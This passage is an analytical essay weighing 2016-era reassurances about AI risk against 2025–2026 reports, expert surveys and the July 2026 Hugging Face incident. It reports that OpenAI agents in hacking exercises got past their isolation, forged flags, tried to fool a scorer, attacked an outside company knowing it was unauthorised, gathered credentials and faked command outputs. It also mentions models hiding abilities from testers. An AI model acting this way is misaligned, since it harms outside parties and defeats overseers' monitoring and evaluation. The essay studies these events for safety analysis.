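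This is more informative than the 2019 statement by the European Commission's expert group that "some" took such concerns seriously and "many others" did not. The 2025 report distinguished the abilities of current systems, on which experts agreed, from forecasts, on which they did not. It also described a middle position, held by people who do not expect a catastrophe but still want work on preventing one. Dietterich and Horvitz had argued for much the same position in 2015.

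The second edition still concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but said the systems were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. It also said it had become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. A model that does this may hide a dangerous ability from its testers. The July break-in, five months later, also involved models trying to get around an evaluation.

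Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) says the report identified an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on standard tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. Even developers often cannot predict how a model will acquire new abilities. For the vast majority of risks, there was little systematic data on how common or severe the harms were. The report described it as "unclear" whether current safeguards would work on more capable systems.

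They considered the path of general-purpose AI "deeply uncertain" and wrote that by 2030 progress could plateau, slow down, stay steady or accelerate dramatically. The 2016 Stanford panel, also looking ahead to 2030, had expected AI to arrive gradually, without sudden jumps in technique. The later authors had ten more years of evidence but were less willing to commit to a forecast, mainly because so much depended on unpredictable factors such as technical breakthroughs, energy supplies and chip production.

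That range is so wide that almost any outcome would fit it, which makes it of little use as a forecast. It does help a government that must prepare for more than one outcome. In 2016 the White House could call long-term concerns nearly irrelevant to policy partly because it thought general AI was decades away, and officials who accept the 2026 assessment can't rely on that assumption.

The report also discussed risks to human autonomy. People who hand mental work to AI may lose some of their critical thinking ability, and they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Horvitz suggested in 2014 that people might lose control of AI slowly, and this is one way that could happen. Automation bias also weakens a remedy that ACM recommended in 2023, keeping a human in the loop, because a person who has stopped checking the machine's work is unlikely to catch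 its mistakes.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, first published in May 2025, has the narrower purpose of identifying which safety problems most need work. It builds on the first International AI Safety Report and came out of a meeting of about a hundred researchers and officials in Singapore that April. Its authors include Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark.

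They sorted the research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems in use. The third included the question of how people could monitor and intervene in powerful systems that might actively undermine attempts to control them. IEEE's committee had made a similar request in its 2016 draft, using the term "corrigibility", but no team knew how to meet it then.

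The word "consensus" applies to the list of research topics, not to how likely the danger is. Someone who considers loss of control very unlikely could support the document, as they could the 2015 open letter. It does not commit any government to funding the research. But asking how to control a system that resists implies that such a system is at least possible, which none of the AI100 panels had written in their main conclusions.

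### The UN panel

The United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and selected its members in February 2026. Its mandate is to advance scientific understanding of AI and to inform the UN's deliberations. Bengio and Maria Ressa, an investigative journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the 40-member panel.

The UN panel released a preliminary report in July 2026. Phillips (2026), in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*, a commentary for a firm of patent attorneys, compares it to the work of the UN's climate panel and calls it the first politically neutral global assessment of AI. This overstates its novelty somewhat, since the International AI Safety Report had already appeared twice, though the UN panel has a wider remit that includes language. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak, machine translation has turned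 smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides.

According to Phillips's summary of the report, the gap between rapidly improving abilities and effective ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". This conditional warning covers misuse and accidents as well as AI systems that escape control, and it gives no probability. It is still stronger than anything in AI100's twelve conclusions, and close to ACM's 2023 warning about catastrophic harm, which also did not explain how the harm would come about.

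The UN panel was more specific about what evidence is missing. AI companies know far more than anyone else about how safe their systems are. Without independent testing of the kind required in the drug and aviation industries, assurance that the systems are safe depends largely on the developers' goodwill. Most countries lack the expertise to inspect the AI they use. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025.

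The tests are also unreliable, because AI systems can memorise published answers. The panel reports that performance on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 19% to 88% in a year. Memorisation could explain part of that gain, though most of the problems are private. If most of the gain is real, progress had not slowed much by the middle of 2026, whatever was happening to scaling.

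The warnings from the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report are not fully independent. Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, and he had signed both the 2023 letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction. His views were well known when governments chose him. Both bodies have many other members, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had different leaders.

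At a discussion held alongside the UN General Assembly in September 2026, several members of the UN panel criticised the way people talk about AI risk, as Gulf News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports. A journalist had asked about Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic and warned that people who build AI think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Joelle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer builds the technology, which is a reason for some caution about her view, but Ressa made a similar point, complaining that people had long treated the risk either as the end of everything or as unimportant.

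Bengio asked for "a global rational discussion" that would include both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks, and he distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from it. By that distinction, the break-in at Hugging Face is known, while the claim that more capable systems would do the same on a larger scale, and that people would be unable to stop them, is an extrapolation that experts still disagree about.

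## Do the reasons for reassurance hold up?

Four reasons for calm recur in the professional bodies' documents: no machine has lasting goals of its own, human-level AI is decades away, a distant danger needs no policy today, and experts agree. None was foolish in 2016. By November 2026 much more evidence was available to test them, including the July break-in at Hugging Face and several large surveys of researchers.

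### No machine has lasting goals of its own

The 2016 Stanford panel relied mainly on this reason. The best case for it is that AI systems get their goals from tasks that people set. A chess program has no goal once the game is over, so it has no reason to hide its abilities for months or to avoid being switched off next week. In Bostrom's example, a system cooperates until it is strong enough to resist, which requires a goal that outlasts any single task.

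The Hugging Face incident is the best test of this reason so far. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents (copies of its models that can act on a computer) through a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

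According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

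The agents wanted a good test score, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the exercises. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject flags obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI put more weight on agents looking for solutions online. OpenAI also disclosed that its own version of the scorer never checked how the agents had obtained the flags, so the attack did not raise their scores.

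Pursuing one task persistently is different from holding a long-term goal. A persistent agent keeps trying until it succeeds or its run ends. An agent with a long-term goal would carry it from one task to the next, and might do badly on today's task to advance it. Most of the evidence from July fits persistence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, noted that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some agents ended their own runs to get the others information about the scorer, which a system that valued its own survival would be unlikely to do.

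The distinction is less clear for the group than for its members. The agent that set up the message board passed its research to another agent with the same exercise and a larger budget, and the group's projects continued after individual agents had stopped. OpenAI found that some agents no longer reasoned about their own exercises and instead collected access and credentials for what they called the "swarm". The group therefore had aims that outlasted any one agent, though these lasted days rather than years and grew out of the exercises.

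The Stanford panel's test also included "intent", and the July evidence on intent is less reassuring. Agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, then attacked it anyway.

The bigger problem with this reason for reassurance is that the damage did not require long-term goals. Bostrom argued that a capable system has reason to gather resources and avoid interference whatever its task, and the agents gathered credentials and tampered with records to pass an exam. A reader of Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, because the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and found that hiding information helped. That is probably a fair description of most of them, but it is very close to Bostrom's argument, so it is a weak objection to him.

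Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, drew a much stronger conclusion in the essay. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This personal view is hard to assess because nobody has a way to measure that distance. Her narrower point is better supported. She wrote that the agents could easily have tried to fool human investigators if they had happened to focus on people instead of the scorer, though they were not "playing the long game". They had faked the output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, but only in small tests that were easy to spot.

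People could still stop the agents but were slow to notice them. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

The investigators looked almost entirely at one week, relied on error-prone AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and let OpenAI remove confidential details, although they said it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They did not find an agent with lasting goals of its own, but a search this limited could have missed one.

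### Human-level AI is decades away

The best argument for this reason is that the field has often predicted too much too soon. Herbert Simon's chess forecast came true thirty years late, and in 2016 each AI system still did one narrow job. Most of the AAAI fellows whom Etzioni polled that year put superintelligence more than 25 years away or ruled it out.

The White House cited a survey by Müller and Bostrom (2025), *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Its respondents expected human-level AI somewhat sooner, but still decades away, and saw about a one-in-three chance that it would turn out badly for humanity.

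The longest series of forecasts comes from the research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. It asks about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. The latest survey dates from December 2024 but was published only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the results of all four.

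| Round | Year by which respondents gave even odds | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date hardly moved in the first six years. It then moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, with ChatGPT released in between, and another five years earlier the following year. Because the forecast shifted by 17 years in two years, it is a poor basis for confidence in any particular date, including the newest.

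The answers also depend heavily on the question. In the 2024 survey, the date for even odds that machines could do every task was 2042, but for every occupation it was 2098. This makes little sense, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the gap. A sceptic could therefore cite the survey for the later date and a worried researcher for the earlier one.

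Another source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. One of its scenarios is "rapid" progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match to reality. The experts therefore expected to disagree with one another about how far AI had come. The 23% is not the probability of the scenario, and the institute changed the wording of its report after a critic pointed out the difference.

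The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and their answers were even more scattered. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible. Yet 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. The first three groups add up to 66%, so at least 18% of the researchers must have thought AGI needed a breakthrough but was already here or less than about five years away, though some of them may have thought the breakthrough had already happened. With only 103 respondents, the spread of answers matters more than the exact percentages.

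"Decades away" could still turn out to be right. The year 2042 was 26 years away in 2016 and still 16 years away in late 2026. But the confidence has not held up. In 2016 the White House's science council called it very unlikely that machines would match broad human intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. Respondents in the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so their estimate for 2036 must have been between 10% and 50%.

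The newest AI Impacts figures may be out of date as well, since respondents answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026. Researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented, because their employers publish less than they used to. Portfolio notes that the typical LEAP expert expects much less progress than the heads of those companies do, but company heads have an interest in sounding confident about their products.

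### A remote risk needs no policy yet

The White House argued in 2016 that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. A second argument for waiting is that early work is wasted, because researchers who try to control a machine that does not exist will probably make the wrong assumptions about its design. Nobody could have written useful safety rules for jet aircraft before the Wright brothers flew. A third is that discrimination and fraud are happening now, and people who work on distant dangers are not working on those.

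Russell and others reply that when to start preparing for a danger depends on how long preparation takes, as well as how far off the danger is. Dafoe and Russell compared AI with climate change for this reason in their answer to Etzioni. Yoshua Bengio makes a similar comparison but thinks AI may be worse. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that climate change left people decades to respond and AI may not.

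Agreements between governments also take time. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) suggested that an AI slowdown might be harder to agree on than the US-Soviet nuclear treaties were.

An invented example shows how the lead-time argument works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that dangerously capable AI arrives within 25 years, and that the safety work takes 20 years and is of no use until it is complete. To be ready for an arrival in year 25, researchers must start by year 5. A government that waits until such AI looks ten years away will start in year 15 and finish in year 35, ten years too late.

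Starting immediately would lower the chance of AI arriving before the safeguards only from 10% to 8%. The safeguards would be ready in year 20, in time for only the last five years of the period, which account for 2 of the 10 percentage points.

That could still be a bargain. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, 2 percentage points are worth $200 billion, against $20 billion for 20 years of work at $1 billion a year. The early work would break even with a one-in-ten chance of suiting the AI systems that eventually arrived. If the catastrophe would cost only $1 trillion, the work would have to be certain to suit them to break even.

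The objection about waste is therefore good if the harm is modest or if early work is almost certain to be useless. But judging it requires numbers, and the White House did not discuss how long the safety work might take. The example also shows that methods taking 10 years instead of 20 would cut the chance of being unprepared to 4%, a much bigger improvement than starting the 20-year work at once.

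The past decade offers some evidence on whether early work on AI risk is wasted. OpenAI blamed the July incident partly on reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Its example was about ten years old, a program that was meant to win a boat race but went round in circles collecting points instead. Researchers in 2016 had therefore identified the right problem. IEEE's committee asked for secure test environments that year, and in August 2026 OpenAI promised to isolate its own better. This early work was not wasted, but it did not prevent the incident.

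Other evidence supports the sceptics. Developers now steer their models partly with the plain-English principles that Conitzer and Russell described in AAAI's 2025 report. A safety programme in 2016 could hardly have perfected this method, which needs language models that did not yet exist. Early work seems most useful when it identifies general problems or builds institutions, and least useful when it depends on a particular design.

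There is also a case for waiting for warnings before acting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a LEAP survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period by 2100. The typical estimate was 2% if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress was riskier because it left policy and society less time to adapt. But some of them expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one that large could happen.

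The July incident partly supports this hope. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", locked away the model mainly responsible, and delayed training of its most advanced models. Cotra doubted that the next warning would be as clear, because later agents could hide their actions better and companies could cover up what they found. Governments may also be slow to act on a warning. The typical LEAP expert saw only a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

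### The experts agree

The 2009 AAAI panel reported "overall skepticism", AAAI said in its reply to the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical, and Etzioni's headline cited "experts". Appealing to expert opinion is reasonable when the experts do hold that opinion, because people who build AI systems know their weaknesses, and outsiders often mistake an impressive demonstration for general ability.

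Panels and surveys are both poor evidence of agreement. Panel members have time to discuss a question, but they are few and someone chose them. Surveys reach many more people, but most of those invited don't reply, and those who do answer in minutes.

In the first AI Impacts survey, held in 2016, the same year as the Stanford report, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. AAAI could fairly call most researchers sceptical, because someone who says 5% thinks that catastrophe is very unlikely. But few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing, and the Stanford panel did not mention that many researchers saw a risk of this size.

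The later rounds also included a question about the chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. These figures are not strictly comparable with the 2016 figure, because disempowerment is broader than extinction and easier to imagine.

People often leave out that the question also covered a future in which people survive without power. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a report by the public affairs broadcaster TVW, Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median view among researchers as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The respondents had not said that, since some may have had the other future in mind. The press had made a similar mistake in January 2024. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines all said in one way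 or another that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

The median also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. In the 2024 round, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of the worst outcomes, including 26% who gave at least 25%, while the rest gave less than 10%. When asked which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. They agreed much more about research, with 72% wanting more work on AI safety.

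Many respondents were also more worried about other risks. Portfolio reports that 83% thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. This supports the 2021 Stanford panel's choice of subjects, but 46% is far too many to dismiss the worry as a fantasy of the popular press.

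Who replied to these surveys, and how many, matters as much as the question. About 22% of the researchers invited in 2016 replied. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results are too pessimistic if worried researchers are more likely to reply, or too optimistic if people who find the subject uncomfortable ignore the invitation, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

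Results depend heavily on the sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, with a question adapted from the 2023 one. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times what researchers had said. People who attend an event about extinction are not typical, and the question and date also differed slightly.

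A panel of specialists in AI risk has a similar bias. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. They report that some participants nominated themselves or were referred by a colleague, and that only 20% of those invited directly completed the survey. The 272 participants put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 types of risk, if companies and governments carried on as usual. But "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

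| Survey | Who replied | Outcome | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 round | 352 AI researchers | "Extremely bad", such as extinction | Median 5% |
| 2023 round | 1,321 AI researchers, of 2,778 in the whole survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| 2024 round | 1,580 AI researchers in the whole survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
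| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Self-selected audience | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 40–60% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | 272 experts on AI risk | Over a million deaths or $100 billion lost through AI's dangerous capabilities, within five years | Mean 21.5% |

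Small polls from late 2026 show the same division. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of the 103 researchers Cybernews polled gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century, while almost half expected AI to be good for humanity overall. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said too little was known to estimate it.

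The third group's answer is easy to defend, but it counts against both the precise percentages and the claim that experts agree there is little to fear. In 2016 most researchers agreed that no catastrophe was about to happen, but that year's survey already showed that they disagreed about the long term.

### The 2016 claims as worded

The 2016 documents limit several of their claims, and it would be unfair to judge them on predictions they did not make. The Stanford panel gave 2030 as its horizon, so its claim about an imminent threat still had about four years left in November 2026. It also left "near future" undefined. If the phrase means ten years, which is a reasonable reading, that period has just ended.

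| Claim in 2016 | Limit | Standing in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford: no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind | 2030 | Right so far about the threat; "no cause for concern" is harder to defend after July |
| Stanford: no machine has self-sustaining long-term goals and intent | 2016 | True when written |
| Stanford: such machines are unlikely soon | "Near future" | No clear counterexample, but the terms are too vague to settle it |
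| Stanford: AI systems are unlikely to choose on their own to harm people | Near term | Weaker; agents knowingly attacked a company without instructions, though OpenAI's account describes stolen data, not injuries |
| Stanford: superhuman robots are "probably" not even possible | None | Still unsupported; researchers now give even odds of machines that do every task better by 2042 |
| White House: human-level AI is very unlikely within 20 years | 2036 | Undecided, but recent forecasts make "very unlikely" look overconfident |
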